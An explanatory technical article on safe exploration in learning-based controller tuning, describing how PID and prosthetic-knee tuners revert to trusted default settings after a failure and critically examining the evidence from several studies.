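# Safe exploration by returning a learning controller to default settings after a failure

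## Tuning a controller by trial and error, and why it needs a default

A feedback controller measures what a machine is doing and acts on the machine to bring it towards a target, as a household thermostat does with temperature. *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Lakhani, Chowdhury and Lu, 2021) reports that more than 80% of controllers in the process industry are proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers. A PID controller computes its action from the present error, the error accumulated so far and the rate at which the error is changing. A few numbers, called the controller's parameters or settings, determine how strongly it reacts to each of these, and somebody has to choose them. Engineers call the system being controlled the plant, which can be a quadcopter, or a prosthetic knee together with the person walking on it.

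Choosing a controller's parameters by hand takes expertise and many attempts. Researchers increasingly use learning algorithms for this job, which run the plant with one set of parameters, record a score and propose another set. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 papers that apply one family of these algorithms, Bayesian optimization, to real hardware. But some settings make a quadcopter crash or a walker stumble, and the algorithm has to try settings to learn how they perform. One remedy is to restore the default settings, a set of parameters that people already trust, when a trial goes wrong. The plant settles under the default settings, and then the search continues.

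### A plant with one number to tune

A very small plant is enough to show the problem. Let x be its state, here the distance from the target, and let u be the controller's action. At each time step

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t).

With no action (u = 0) the distance grows by 20% a step. The controller pushes back in proportion to the distance, u = −k·x, so k is the only setting. Substituting gives

x(t+1) = (1.2 − k)·x(t),

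and everything now depends on the factor 1.2 − k. If its size is below 1, the distance dies away. That happens only for k between 0.2 and 2.2.

Here, "stable" means that the distance dies away over time. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes stability, where a system that starts near its target stays near it, from asymptotic stability, where the system also converges to the target. The range above is for asymptotic stability. At exactly 0.2 or 2.2, the distance neither grows nor shrinks. For larger linear plants, matrices replace the numbers in the equation, and the condition is that every eigenvalue of the closed-loop matrix lies inside the unit circle. With one variable, the only eigenvalue is 1.2 − k.

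Suppose the plant starts at x = 1. With k = 1.0, each step multiplies x by 0.2, so x goes to 0.2, 0.04, 0.008. If k is 2.5 instead, the factor is −1.3, and x goes to −1.3, 1.69, −2.20, 2.86, −3.71, reaching almost 14 after ten steps. The controller with k = 2.5 pushes in the right direction every time, but so hard that the plant lands further out on the other side.

Anyone who knew that the coefficient was 1.2 could calculate the best setting (k = 1.2, which reaches the target in one step) and would not need a learner. The safe range also depends on the plant. If the coefficient were 1.5, k would have to lie between 0.5 and 2.5, so k = 0.3 would be unstable, although it is stable when the coefficient is 1.2. Lakhani and colleagues point out that the region of stable settings for real PID loops is usually extremely hard to work out, so nobody can simply restrict the learner to it beforehand.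 Choosing a cautious default requires less knowledge, because k = 1.0 is stable for any coefficient between 0 and 2.

A trial, or episode, is one run of the plant under one proposed setting, after which the learner gets a score. In an example from Stenger and colleagues, a cart balances a pole upright for 30 seconds while its target position jumps three times, and the score combines the errors with the controller's effort. For the small plant, let a trial be ten time steps starting at x = 1, and let its score be the sum of x² over those steps, so lower is better. The score is then 1.96 for k = 0.5, 1.04 for k = 1.0, 1.00 for k = 1.2 and 274 for k = 2.5.

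### How a learner picks the next setting

Reinforcement learning improves a rule for acting by trying actions and making the better-rewarded ones more likely. In controller tuning, the action can be a choice of settings. The learner that Lakhani and colleagues built outputs three PID numbers, adds random noise to them, holds them for a whole trial and then updates itself from the score. It uses two neural networks, an actor that produces the settings and a critic that estimates how well given settings will score. The actor shifts towards settings that the critic rates higher. Without the noise, the actor would keep producing much the same numbers and the critic would have little to compare. But the noise is not restricted to the stable range. If the actor for the small plant produced k = 1.9, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, about one trial in six would use a value above 2.2.

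Bayesian optimization needs fewer trials. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the costs measured so far. For every setting, the model gives a predicted cost μ and an uncertainty σ, which is larger far from settings already tried. An acquisition function then uses μ and σ to choose the next setting to try. One of the simplest picks the setting with the lowest μ − βσ, where the user sets β. A setting can therefore be chosen because its predicted cost is low or because its uncertainty is high.

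Suppose the optimizer may choose any k from 0 to 3 and has tried 0.5 and 1.0. Cost fell as k rose, and uncertainty is largest at k = 3, so k = 3 is a reasonable next proposal. It would multiply the distance from the target by about 357 in ten steps. Real optimizers do go to the edge of the range. On the cart with the pole, after three random trials, the algorithm next chose the lowest value allowed. Failures are often near the edges. In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026), three people each used fifteen trials to tune two timing parameters of a quadcopter's backflip by comparing flips. Each person had two or three crashes, near the boundaries of the permitted settings.

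Neither kind of learner has any warning before a failure. García and Fernández (2014) point out in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* that a learner exploring at random must visit an undesirable state before it can label that state undesirable. They add that the common strategy of acting at random some fraction of the time may constantly crash a helicopter. The score can mislead even after a failure. Lakhani and colleagues note that maximizing the score has no direct connection with stability, especially when trials are short. On the small plant, a twenty-step trial with k = 2.5 that starts at x = 0.01 ends at about x = 1.9, so this unstable controller might pass for a mediocre one.

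Menn and colleagues also tuned the swing-up of a real pendulum. A standard optimizer that used a person's comparisons and had no special way to register a failure failed to swing the pendulum up in 8 of 20 trials. Random search failed in 9. Each method was run only once, so the difference between 8 and 9 isn't meaningful, but the results give little reason to think that ordinary optimization avoids bad settings by itself.

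*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) considers the case where a controller's performance must never fall below a minimum, and points out that no algorithm can solve this problem without additional assumptions. A default is a modest assumption of this kind, because it requires only that one setting be safe. Safe Bayesian optimization also starts from a trusted setting, but adds assumptions about how smoothly performance varies so that it can explore outwards. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) provides some evidence that such prior knowledge helps. In its comparison across four control tasks, methods that started from safe prior controllers tended to be safer and perform better within a limited training budget, while methods that learned safety from their own violations could commit more of them during training.

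### What happens when a trial goes wrong

Suppose the small plant has a default of k = 1.0, and any |x| above 3 counts as a failure. The learner proposes k = 2.5, the trial starts at x = 1, and at the fifth step x reaches −3.71. This fires the *trigger*, the rule that monitors the measurements, and k returns to 1.0 (*reversion*). The plant then runs under the default until x is back near zero (*recovery*), after which the learner may propose a setting again (*resumption*). The method also needs *memory*, some record that k = 2.5 failed. Without it, the learner could propose 2.5, or 2.6, in the next trial.

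Real schemes carry out these steps differently. *Towards Expedited Impedance Tuning of a Robotic Prosthesis for Personalized Gait Assistance* (2020) describes tuning the settings that govern the mechanical behaviour of a prosthetic knee. When the peak error in the knee's movement exceeds 12 degrees, the controller returns to the parameters it had at the start of the session. Lakhani and colleagues add up the squared error during a trial and restore the default once the sum exceeds a benchmark from an earlier run under the default. The rest of the trial serves as recovery. As a memory of the failure, they record the bad total score against the settings the learner proposed, although the default was running by the end.

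Returning to the default settings can't fix every failure. A quadcopter lying on the floor needs a person to pick it up, whatever its settings, which is a hard reset. In the backflip experiment, the median crashed trial lasted 75 seconds and the median successful one 25. The trigger therefore has to fire while the default can still recover the plant.

### Dangerous settings and dangerous states

Dangerous settings and dangerous states are easy to confuse, and the literature discusses both, often without distinguishing them. A dangerous setting is a value of k, such as 2.5, under which the plant will not settle. A dangerous state is a value of x from which harm is close or already unavoidable. García and Fernández define danger in terms of states, with an error state being one in which control ends with damage or injury. Menn and colleagues define it in terms of settings, with a function that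 returns 1 for parameters that do not cause a crash and 0 for parameters that do. The notation adds to the confusion because x stands for the settings in their equations, but for the state of the plant here and in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026).

A setting can be dangerous while the state is harmless, and vice versa. With k = 2.5 and x = 0, the setting is dangerous, but the plant stays still until a disturbance moves it. With k = 1.0 and x = 50, the setting is safe, but a person attached to the plant may already be falling. Schoellig and colleagues explain that a state can also respect every limit now and still make a later violation unavoidable.

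Restoring the default changes the setting immediately but leaves the state where it was. If the trigger fires at x = −3.71, the default starts from there and removes four fifths of the remaining distance at each step, so recovery takes time. A real motor with limited force might not be able to recover from far out. The states from which the default can recover make up its recoverable region.

This delay is also why the learner should wait before it resumes. Suppose it skips recovery and tries k = 1.2, the best setting, with the plant still at −3.71. The trial has a cost of 13.8. From the usual starting point, the cost is 1.00 for k = 1.2 and only 1.96 even for the sluggish k = 0.5. The learner would rate the best setting poorly because of the state in which another setting had left the plant.

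### Fixed parameters or a learned recovery policy

Some methods with "recovery" in their name work quite differently. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) extends one of these, Recovery RL, in which the learner trains two policies, one for the task and one for getting out of danger. Before each action, a third learned function estimates the risk that the action will lead to a violation later on. If the estimate is above a threshold the user has chosen, the recovery policy's action replaces the task policy's action for that step. Control can switch between the two policies many times within one trial.

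On the small plant, the default always computes u = −1.0·x, whereas a recovery policy could learn a different push for each value of x. Luo and colleagues note that the learner needs enough examples of unsafe behaviour to learn what is safe, and that the more of these it generates, the less protection it provides. They therefore supply recorded examples from similar environments, which cut violations by up to half in simulation. A fixed default needs no such examples, and an engineer can test it alone before learning starts, knowing that learning will not change it. Its weakness is that it follows the same rule even in states that nobody tested.

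How much protection reversion gives in practice therefore depends on three things. The first is whether it stops repeated failures or only cuts each one short. Restoring k = 1.0 ends the trial of k = 2.5 but does not by itself change what the learner proposes next. The second is how many recovery runs the plant needs before exploration can resume, and who or what performs them. The third is whether the default is safe. For the prosthetic knee, the evidence before each trial was that the wearer could walk without holding the handrail, or said that the setting was all right.

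## Resetting the parameters between adjustments: the prosthetic knee

A powered knee prosthesis has a motor at the joint, so unlike a passive knee, it can add energy to a stride. Prosthetists can spend hours manually setting how the motor responds to a single wearer. Nobody has equations for how a particular person will react to a new setting, so the learner has to learn this while that person walks.

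The worst failure is a fall, so the controller can't be left to fail freely while it learns. According to IEEE Spectrum's *AI Helps Amputees Walk With a Robotic Knee*, Jennie Si, an engineer on an early project to test such a controller on people, wondered whether wearers could fall in some runs so the algorithm could learn from the falls. Helen Huang, whose laboratory ran the tests, rejected the idea for safety reasons. Wen, Brandt and colleagues reported in *Online Reinforcement Learning Control for the Personalization of a Robotic Knee Prosthesis* that one able-bodied person and one amputee reached the target gait after an average of 300 gait cycles, or ten minutes of walking.

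### Twelve settings

A gait cycle runs from one heel strike to the next heel strike of the same foot. The knee's controller divides it into four phases. In stance flexion the knee bends a little as it takes the body's weight, and in stance extension it straightens again. In swing flexion it bends so that the foot clears the ground, and in swing extension it straightens for the next step. Within each phase, the motor produces a torque

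τ = K(θₑ − θ) − Cω,

where θ is the knee angle and ω is how fast that angle is changing. The other three symbols are settings: the stiffness K, the equilibrium angle θₑ and the damping C. Three settings in each of four phases make twelve.

The joint behaves like a spring with a damper. Suppose the stiffness K is 3 newton-metres per degree, the equilibrium angle θₑ is 10 degrees and the damping coefficient C is 0.05. If the knee is at 16 degrees and bending further at 50 degrees per second, the spring term is 3 × (10 − 16) = −18 and the damping term is −2.5, so the motor straightens the knee with 20.5 newton-metres of torque. Doubling K would raise the torque to 38.5. The knee hardly bends under load if it is too stiff and may give way if it is too soft. The phases also affect one another, because each begins with the knee wherever the previous phase left it.

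### A policy that makes small changes

The knee learner in Li, Wen and colleagues' *Towards Expedited Impedance Tuning of a Robotic Prosthesis for Personalized Gait Assistance* outputs changes to the current settings, whereas the PID learner of Lakhani and colleagues outputs complete settings. The knee learner describes each phase of the gait by two errors. The peak error is the difference between the knee's most extreme angle in that phase and the same angle in typical able-bodied walking, and the duration error is the corresponding difference in timing. A tuning policy, learned separately for each phase, takes these two errors and returns three adjustments, ΔK, Δθₑ and ΔC. The algorithm limits the size of these adjustments, so one update can move the equilibrium angle by at most half a degree, or one degree in swing flexion.

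After each update the learner receives a penalty of p² + 0.5d², plus a small amount for large adjustments. Here p is the peak error divided by 8 degrees, and d is the duration error divided by 24% of the gait cycle. A peak error of 1.5 degrees and a duration error of 3% together add 0.043 to the penalty, whereas a peak error of 12 degrees alone adds 2.25.

The learner improves the policy by policy iteration, which alternates two steps. First it uses a batch of 15 updates to estimate the total future cost of making a given adjustment at given errors and then following the current policy. Then it builds a new policy that picks the adjustment with the lowest estimated cost. The estimate is a quadratic function of five variables (two errors and three adjustments), so it has only 15 coefficients to learn. Li and colleagues also constrain the estimate to be non-negative, because a sum of squared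 errors cannot be negative. Both choices help the learner work with the little data a walker can supply before tiring.

### The reset rule

The learner updates the settings every four gait cycles, or roughly every seven seconds of walking, and averages its measurements over those cycles to reduce the effect of natural variation between strides. When a peak error beyond ±12 degrees triggers the reset, the controller discards all the adjustments made since the start of the session, and the policy begins again from the initial settings. (The researchers call a whole session a trial. In the sense used so far, each stretch of four gait cycles is a trial.)

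Because the policy moves in small steps, it usually takes many updates to reach settings that break the limit. Ten updates could move an equilibrium angle by five degrees, and a reset undoes all ten, including any that improved the gait. Going back only two or three updates would preserve more of any improvement, but nobody would have checked those settings beforehand.

The evidence for the default is modest. Li and colleagues draw the initial settings at random and keep only those that the wearer approves or with which the experimenter sees the wearer walk without the handrail. This check covers a short walk at the start of a session (a later section discusses how much such a check is worth), and all four participants had already practised until they could walk comfortably and confidently without the handrail. In *Reinforcement Learning Control of Robotic Knee With Human-in-the-Loop*, Gao,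 Si and colleagues suggest taking the default from the settings that manufacturers or trained technicians already supply.

The figure of 12 degrees comes from measurements of normal walking, where it covers two standard deviations of the variation between people. It therefore identifies unusual gaits and was not derived from data on falls. The initial settings are also useful for policy iteration, which needs a starting policy that keeps the system under control. A policy that leaves the settings unchanged qualifies, since the wearer can already walk with them.

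A trigger like this can catch a gradual drift towards bad settings, but it is poorly suited to a stumble, which can be over within one stride. Li and colleagues do not specify whether the limit applies to each stride or to the four-stride average. If it applies to the average, one stride with an error of 30 degrees and three with errors of 2 degrees would average 9 degrees, and the trigger would not fire.

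The controller also has no separate recovery run. The next update is due four gait cycles after a reset, so the wearer has about seven seconds under the initial settings before the policy changes them again. That may be enough if the wearer's gait has drifted, but recovering from a loss of balance might take longer.

### What a reset does to the training

People can walk for only 30 to 60 minutes in a session, so the learner also needs rules for when to stop changing its policy. After every 15 new updates, it checks two rules. The first stops training if no reset has occurred and the cost is clearly falling, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the slope of a straight line fitted to the costs is entirely below zero. The second stops training if the average cost is below 0.043, the cost of the largest errors that still count as success, whether or not a reset has occurred.

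The paper gives no reason for the difference, but an example suggests one. Suppose the cost climbs steadily from 1.7 to 2.2 over six updates, a reset brings it down to 0.3, and it climbs to 0.7 over the remaining nine. The policy is making the gait worse both before and after the reset. But the reset makes the fitted line slope downwards, with a confidence interval for the slope from about −0.19 to −0.05, so the learner would stop training with a bad policy. The second rule is less vulnerable because the average is low only if the errors are small, whatever the reason.

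Something similar happened with one of the two amputees, who started with a policy learned from an able-bodied participant. The cost rose until the knee hit the safety limit, returned to its initial value after a reset, and then rose again. A reset changes the settings but not the policy, so the same policy may bring the knee back to the same limit. The cycle can end once the learner has enough data to revise the policy. Here the learner revised the stance-flexion policy three times and reached the final version after 45 updates (three batches of 15). The knee met its targets after 72 updates, about nine minutes of walking.

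Li and colleagues do not report how many resets occurred in this session or any other. Neither do Gao and colleagues or Wu, Yao and colleagues in the simulation studies described below. This is a serious gap in the evidence, since a session with one reset and a session with ten could both be reported as a success after 72 updates.

### Thirty-nine updates against 126

The experiments involved four men, two able-bodied and two with an above-knee amputation. The able-bodied men wore the prosthesis on an L-shaped adapter. A session succeeded when, in all four phases, the peak error stayed within 1.5 degrees and the duration error within 3% for eight out of ten consecutive updates. If this had not happened after 135 updates (540 gait cycles), the session counted as a failure.

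In their main comparison, Li and colleagues tested whether the learner should start with a policy trained on earlier data. They chose random initial settings and ran two sessions from those same settings. One session started with a policy trained on 105 recorded updates from the same person, and the other with a random policy. They did this three times with an able-bodied man and once with an amputee, all on a treadmill at 0.6 metres per second.

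| Pair | Participant | Updates with a pre-trained policy | Updates with a random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Able-bodied | 39 | 126 |
| 2 | Able-bodied | 43 | 94 |
| 3 | Able-bodied | 42 | 111 |
| 4 | Amputee | 28 | 53 |

On average, pre-training cut the number of updates from 96 to 38 and saved about seven minutes of walking. The random policy needed revising in all four phases every time, while the pre-trained policy needed it in only one. Pre-training did much better in all four pairs, so its advantage is probably real for these two men, though three of the pairs come from the same person. The first random session came within nine updates of the limit, so a slightly worse start might have failed.

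Pre-training probably improves safety too, because the wearer spends less time walking under a poor policy, but the experiment can't show this without a count of resets. It also can't show how much resetting contributed, because every session allowed it. Testing the controller without resets would expose people to the settings that resets are meant to remove, so a simulator is the natural place for that comparison.

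In two other sessions, the researchers used policies learned on the treadmill for walking on level ground and up a four-degree ramp. Each policy had been learned from the man who then walked with it. These sessions took 46 and 30 updates, and neither policy needed revision. The repeated resets occurred in the session that used a different person's policy. Three sessions are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that a working safety limit is more necessary when the policy was learned from someone other than the wearer.

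### Tighter limits in simulation

Wu, Yao and colleagues used the same kind of reset with a simulated walker in *Robotic Knee Tracking Control to Mimic the Intact Human Knee Profile* (2021). Their prosthetic knee copies the person's other knee instead of a fixed target, and the learner updates the settings after every gait cycle. They limited angle errors to 1.5 standard deviations of normal knee angles in each phase (10.5, 7.5, 9 and 6 degrees) and duration errors to 12%.

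These figures imply standard deviations of 7, 5, 6 and 4 degrees. A uniform limit of 12 degrees is therefore much looser in swing extension, where it equals 3 standard deviations, than in stance flexion, where it equals 1.7. Separate limits for each phase avoid this, but they are still based on how people normally walk and not on when they fall.

When the error exceeds a limit, the simulation restores the initial settings but keeps the weights of the learner's neural networks, so the reset does not erase what it has learned. The procedure then starts again, with the simulator setting the walking speed and putting both knees at small angles. This also resets the state of the plant, which is easy in a simulator, whereas a real wearer has to get back to a normal gait by walking.

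Wu and colleagues ran 30 training sessions of up to 500 gait cycles in each of three scenarios. On level ground, all 30 sessions succeeded, after an average of 65 updates. The success rate was 97% when the target gait kept changing and 80% when the walking pace changed. A session failed if it missed the targets within the time allowed, so these percentages don't measure how often falls occurred. The standard deviation on level ground was 85 updates, larger than the average, so some sessions must have taken far longer than most. Repeated resets could be one cause, but the results don't show whether they were.

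Gao and colleagues also required errors to stay within safety limits over sessions of up to 500 simulated gait cycles. They prove that each new policy keeps the system stable if the first policy does and the learner estimates costs exactly. The proof therefore relies on a good starting point, like the reset.

*Reinforcement Learning Impedance Control of a Robotic Prosthesis* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the same four angle limits for later tests with two able-bodied people and one amputee, who wore a fall-arrest harness, but it describes no reset. One able-bodied participant started with a peak error of 13.8 degrees in swing flexion, where the limit was 9. A reset to the initial settings would have been useless in this session, because the error under those settings already exceeded the limit and would have immediately triggered a reset to the same settings.

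The controller can also correct some excursions without a reset. *Reinforcement Learning Enabled Automatic Impedance Control of a Robotic Knee Prosthesis* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that one participant's errors in two phases started within the 2-degree tolerance, drifted out of it and came back within 20 updates. The paper again describes no reset. A trigger set just outside the tolerance would have reset the parameters before the errors came back. The 12-degree trigger leaves the controller plenty of room to correct its own errors, but lets the wearer walk with larger errors first.

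### A commercial knee without a reset

Liu, Sverrisson and colleagues (2026) applied the same learning algorithm to the Power Knee, made by the Icelandic company Össur, in *Personalization of a Commercial Powered Knee Prosthesis Under Clinically Realistic Conditions*. They don't describe any return to default settings. The learner has no access to the knee's internal controller and can adjust only the four settings that prosthetists use when fitting it, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Each update must keep a setting within this scale and can change it by at most 0.15, so crossing the whole range takes at least seven updates. An overhead harness was in place to catch the wearer in a fall.

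This arrangement replaces one trusted set of settings with a trusted range for each setting. The advantage is that the ranges apply from the first update, whereas a reset happens only after a measurement becomes unacceptable. But four values that are each acceptable may still be a bad combination for a particular person, and without a reset the learner can correct them only through further updates.

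Three non-disabled men wore the prosthetic knee on an adapter and walked at their own pace along a five-metre walkway. The learner adjusted the settings every six gait cycles. Starting from random settings, the three reached the first target gait in 8, 10 and 18 adjustments, and one reached a second target in 8. Reaching a target took between 1.7 and 4.2 minutes of walking. In the three sessions with the first target, the peak angle in swing was initially off by 17 to 21 degrees, so the 12-degree rule would have fired immediately here as well.

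One man stumbled in both of his sessions, at the second step in one and at the third in the other. The error in his peak stance angle rose to about 7 and 14 degrees, and his gait recovered within one step both times. Nobody fell or needed the harness. Only the larger error would have triggered the 12-degree rule, and it isn't clear that the rule would have helped, since the gait recovered without it. Liu and colleagues take the recoveries as a sign that the tuner can handle stumbles. The man's own reflexes may explain much of the recovery, and an amputee might not recover as easily.

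These sessions also involved little exploration. The policy came from a fourth non-disabled man, who had walked on a treadmill through 150 random adjustments. The learner was due to revise this policy after 12 steps, but three of the four sessions ended before then. The results therefore support using a ready-made policy within a bounded range more than they support learning from scratch without a reset.

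The researchers call the work a feasibility study and say they must repeat it with amputees. Four sessions are also too few to show much about safety. If the sessions are assumed to be independent, four without a fall are still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a fall in about half of all sessions.

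## Restoring the default during a trial: a supervisor for PID tuning

The prosthetic knee gets new settings every few seconds of walking, but a single trial in a chemical process can last minutes or hours, and bad settings can cause damage long before it ends. Lakhani and colleagues, chemical engineers at Texas Tech University, therefore check the measurements at every time step and restore the default mid-trial if necessary. The damage is usually economic. An unstable controller is unlikely to injure anyone in a plant with emergency shutdown systems, as van Niekerk, le Roux and Craig explain in *Reinforcement learning based automatic tuning of PID controllers* (2025), but it can halt production or degrade the product.

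### The three settings

In a PID controller, the action u depends on the error e, which is the target (called the setpoint) minus the measured output:

u = Kp · (e + S/Ti + Td · r).

Here S is the sum of all errors so far and r is the rate at which the error is changing. The action u might be how far a valve is open. The gain Kp scales the whole response. A smaller integral time Ti gives past errors more weight. Without the integral term, the output could settle permanently a little away from the setpoint. The derivative time Td determines how strongly the controller brakes when the output is already moving quickly.

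Lakhani and colleagues tested their scheme only in simulation, on the process

G(s) = 0.3 · e^(−10s) / (25s² + 10s + 1).

Each one-unit change in the valve position u eventually changes the output by 0.3. The output doesn't respond for the first ten seconds, and the change then passes through two successive five-second lags. The setpoint is 7.5, so the valve has to end up at 25 on a scale from 0 to 100.

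The default is Kp = 4.56, Ti = 8.85 and Td = 5.90. When a trial starts, the error is 7.5, so the proportional term contributes 4.56 × 7.5 = 34.2. The integral term adds another 3.9 every second. The output can't respond for ten seconds, and by then u has reached about 73, nearly three times what the process needs. The output will overshoot, although the derivative term reduces the overshoot by subtracting 27 from u when the output is rising by one unit per second. If a learner tries a higher Kp or a shorter Ti, u rises even further during the ten seconds without feedback, which is why processes with long delays become unstable so easily.

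### The supervisor, step by step

The procedure is short enough to give in full.

1. Before learning starts, run one complete trial under the default. A trial is one jump of the setpoint and the 200 seconds that follow, measured once a second. Add up the squared errors and call the total the benchmark, B.
2. Let the learner propose values of Kp, Ti and Td within the permitted ranges (0 to 10, 0 to 15 and 0 to 10).
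3. Start a new trial with these settings and a running total of zero.
4. At every time step, add the latest squared error to the running total: R(t) = e(0)² + e(1)² + … + e(t)².
5. If R(t) > λB, replace the three settings with the default and keep the default until the trial ends. The engineer chooses λ, which is at least 1.
6. Record the total for the whole trial as the score of the proposed settings, update the learner and return to step 2.

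Because squared errors are never negative, the running total can't fall back below the threshold once it crosses it. The trigger therefore fires at most once per trial, and the controller can't switch back and forth between two sets of parameters. Rapid switching can itself make a loop unstable. Lakhani and colleagues hold the settings constant for a whole trial unless the trigger fires, both to avoid this instability and because a whole response gives a better measure of the settings than a single time step.

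The procedure does not specify what happens to the accumulated error S at the switch. Suppose S is 40 when the trigger fires. Under proposed settings of Kp = 8 and Ti = 4, the integral term contributes 80 to u, and under the default it contributes about 21. If the supervisor changes only the three settings, the valve command jumps by 59 points in one step. An engineer using this on a real plant would probably want to adjust S at the same moment so that the command changes smoothly.

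The simulation uses λ = 1, which also works only without noise. In a noiseless simulation, a second trial of the default gives exactly the same total as the first, so it never exceeds the benchmark. On a real plant the total varies from trial to trial, so settings exactly as good as the default would exceed the benchmark about half the time. An engineer would have to run the default several times and set λ high enough to cover the variation.

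### A threshold that does not fit the formula

Lakhani and colleagues list the benchmark as 15, but this can't be the sum in step 4. The error is 7.5 throughout the ten-second delay whatever the settings are, so the first measurement adds 7.5² = 56.25 to the sum, and the first ten add 562.5. With a threshold of 15, the trigger would fire immediately in every trial. The default would always be in control, and the learner would have nothing to learn from.

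The researchers probably divided the total by the number of steps. Lakhani and colleagues describe the reward in the caption to a later experiment as the negative of the mean squared tracking error. An average of 15 over 200 steps gives a total of 3,000, which is plausible. The divisor must be the full 200 steps, because the average over only the steps so far is 56 from the start and would also set off the trigger at once. The figures below assume a threshold of 3,000.

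It is also unclear whether 15 is the default's error. The researchers use the same number to classify settings as stable or unstable, and say they chose it by looking at the errors of several controllers on the edge of instability. Recalculating the default's response from the published equations gives a total error of roughly 1,900, or an average of about 10, though the exact figure depends on simulation details that the paper doesn't give. If 10 is about right, the trigger allowed one and a half times the default's error, even though λ is listed as 1.

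The same calculation shows that the default is less cautious than the word "conservative" suggests. The output first overshoots to about twice the setpoint and is still oscillating slightly when the trial ends. Raising Kp from 4.56 to about 5.8, with the other two settings unchanged, would make the loop unstable, and measuring only once a second lowers that limit to about 5. Three textbook tuning rules that the researchers tried on the same process gave gains of 3.08, 2.87 and 0.83, all lower than the default's. A poor default gives the supervisor a high benchmark, which makes the trigger fire later.

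### Two thousand simulated trials

In the first experiment, the learner chose only Kp and Ti, and Td was fixed at two thirds of Ti. It proposed many unstable settings early on, then moved towards the best ones. In the second experiment, it chose all three settings, and the researchers compared training with and without the supervisor. They also extended the valve's range from 0–100 to −20–100 so that unstable behaviour could develop further. The valve's limits keep the output from growing forever. With u at most 100, the output can never settle above 30.

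Both learners found good settings within about 2,000 trials, so the supervisor did not prevent learning. Their final settings tracked the setpoint with less error than the three textbook rules, as expected, because only the learners were minimizing that error. Rewards never fell below −20 with the supervisor, but fell as low as −40 in quite a few trials without it. The output kept oscillating in the worst trial without the supervisor and settled in the worst trial with it.

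The total error in the worst trial was about 8,000 without the supervisor and 4,000 with it. The trigger fires at 3,000, so about three quarters of the error in the worst supervised trial built up before the default took over, and the rest came from the recovery. Improving the default could reduce the error from the recovery, but the trigger would have to fire earlier to reduce the error that builds up before it.

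Lakhani and colleagues don't report how many of the 2,000 trials set off the trigger, or how often it stopped a trial whose settings were stable. They also show only one training run of each kind. Reinforcement learning results often vary between runs, so the halving of the worst error is encouraging but not a precise estimate.

### Explored and implemented settings

The paper's main claim is that the supervisor kept the loop stable throughout the learner's exploration. The evidence is a plot of the settings on a map of the stable and unstable regions. All the "implemented" settings lie in the stable region, although some of the "explored" settings do not.

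Explored settings are those in use at the start of a trial, and implemented settings are those in use at the end. If the learner proposes unstable settings and the trigger fires after 60 seconds, the plot shows the default as the implemented point for that trial, even though the unstable settings controlled the process for those 60 seconds. The claim is true of the settings at the end of each trial, but a reader could easily take it to mean the process never ran under unstable settings.

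A second problem is that the map uses the same error threshold as the supervisor. To draw the map, the researchers simulated a trial for every point on a grid with a spacing of 0.2, which for three settings means almost 200,000 points. They classified a point as unstable if its error exceeded 15, the supervisor's threshold, and the output overshot the setpoint. If the map and the training use the same valve limits, and the default is in the stable region, then every implemented point has to be there too. Any settings whose error would exceed 15 set off the trigger, and the default replaces them on the plot, while any settings whose error stays below 15 are stable by definition.

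The plot therefore confirms that the supervisor replaced the settings it was meant to replace, but it is not independent evidence that the remaining settings were stable. Since the simulated process is linear and its equations are known, the researchers could have calculated the stability of each proposal directly. An appendix contains a proof that the output settles after the switch, but the proof relies on the default being stable. A later section examines this proof and a test in which the process slowly changes.

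### What a running total catches and misses

Two examples show how the trigger behaves on this process. The first is a crude on-off controller, which opens the valve fully whenever the output is below 7.5 and shuts it whenever the output is above. It is what a PID controller with far too much gain comes close to, and it never settles. The second is a PID controller with Kp = 0.3 and Ti = 15. It is stable but so slow that the error takes nearly two minutes to halve. With the valve limited to 0–100, the trigger would fire at these times:

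| Threshold | On-off controller | Slow controller |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 (total of 3,000) | about 30 seconds | about 80 seconds |
| λ = 2 (total of 6,000) | about 70 seconds | never |

With λ = 1, the trigger also stops the slow controller, which poses no danger. Lakhani and colleagues distinguish slow controllers from unstable ones in their map, where a large error counts as instability only if there has been an overshoot, but the supervisor has no such condition. These false alarms do little harm to the plant, but they make the recorded score less informative because it then reflects a mixture of the proposed settings and the default. A learner that minimizes error would probably have rejected the slow settings anyway.

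Doubling λ removes the false alarm but lets the on-off controller run for 40 more seconds. During that time the output swings a second time to about 24, more than three times the setpoint. No value of λ avoids this trade-off, because a small error that lasts and a large one that has just begun can produce the same running total.

The trigger can also miss instability. Suppose the output oscillates forever between 3.5 and 11.5, four units either side of the setpoint. The squared error averages 8 per step, or 1,520 over the 190 steps after the delay. Adding the 562 from the delay gives a total of about 2,080, well short of 3,000. The trial would end normally, and the learner would record a mediocre score for settings under which the output never settles.

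Short, large errors can fail to fire the trigger in the same way. Five seconds at 20 units above the setpoint add 2,000 to the total, which may not be enough. In a reactor where a few seconds at 27.5 could ruin the catalyst, an engineer would want a separate limit on the output itself, like the 12-degree limit on the knee.

The trigger would fire sooner if it compared the running total with the default's running total at the same moment, rather than with the default's final total. By the recalculation above, the on-off controller's total would exceed the default's after about 19 seconds, so the trigger would fire 11 seconds earlier. But with λ = 1, this version would also stop any settings whose response starts even slightly more slowly than the default's, so it would need a larger margin.

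The delay would limit even a perfect trigger. The on-off controller's first peak comes at about 26 seconds, but the valve positions that cause it are all set by second 16, when the output has only just passed the setpoint and the measurements show no sign of trouble. When the trigger fires at 30 seconds, the default can't affect the output until second 40. A supervisor that monitors only the output of such a process can shorten a bad trial, but it can't prevent the first swing. For that, it would need a model of the process to predict how the valve's recent positions will affect the output.

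### From simulation to a plant

Running 2,000 trials of 200 seconds each takes more than four and a half days of continuous testing, even for this fast process. *Artificial intelligence based learning methods for the automatic tuning*, a 2026 review by van Niekerk, le Roux and Craig, discusses an ore-grinding circuit where one trial takes about two hours, so 2,000 trials would take about 167 days. The review gives 40 as a realistic number of trials.

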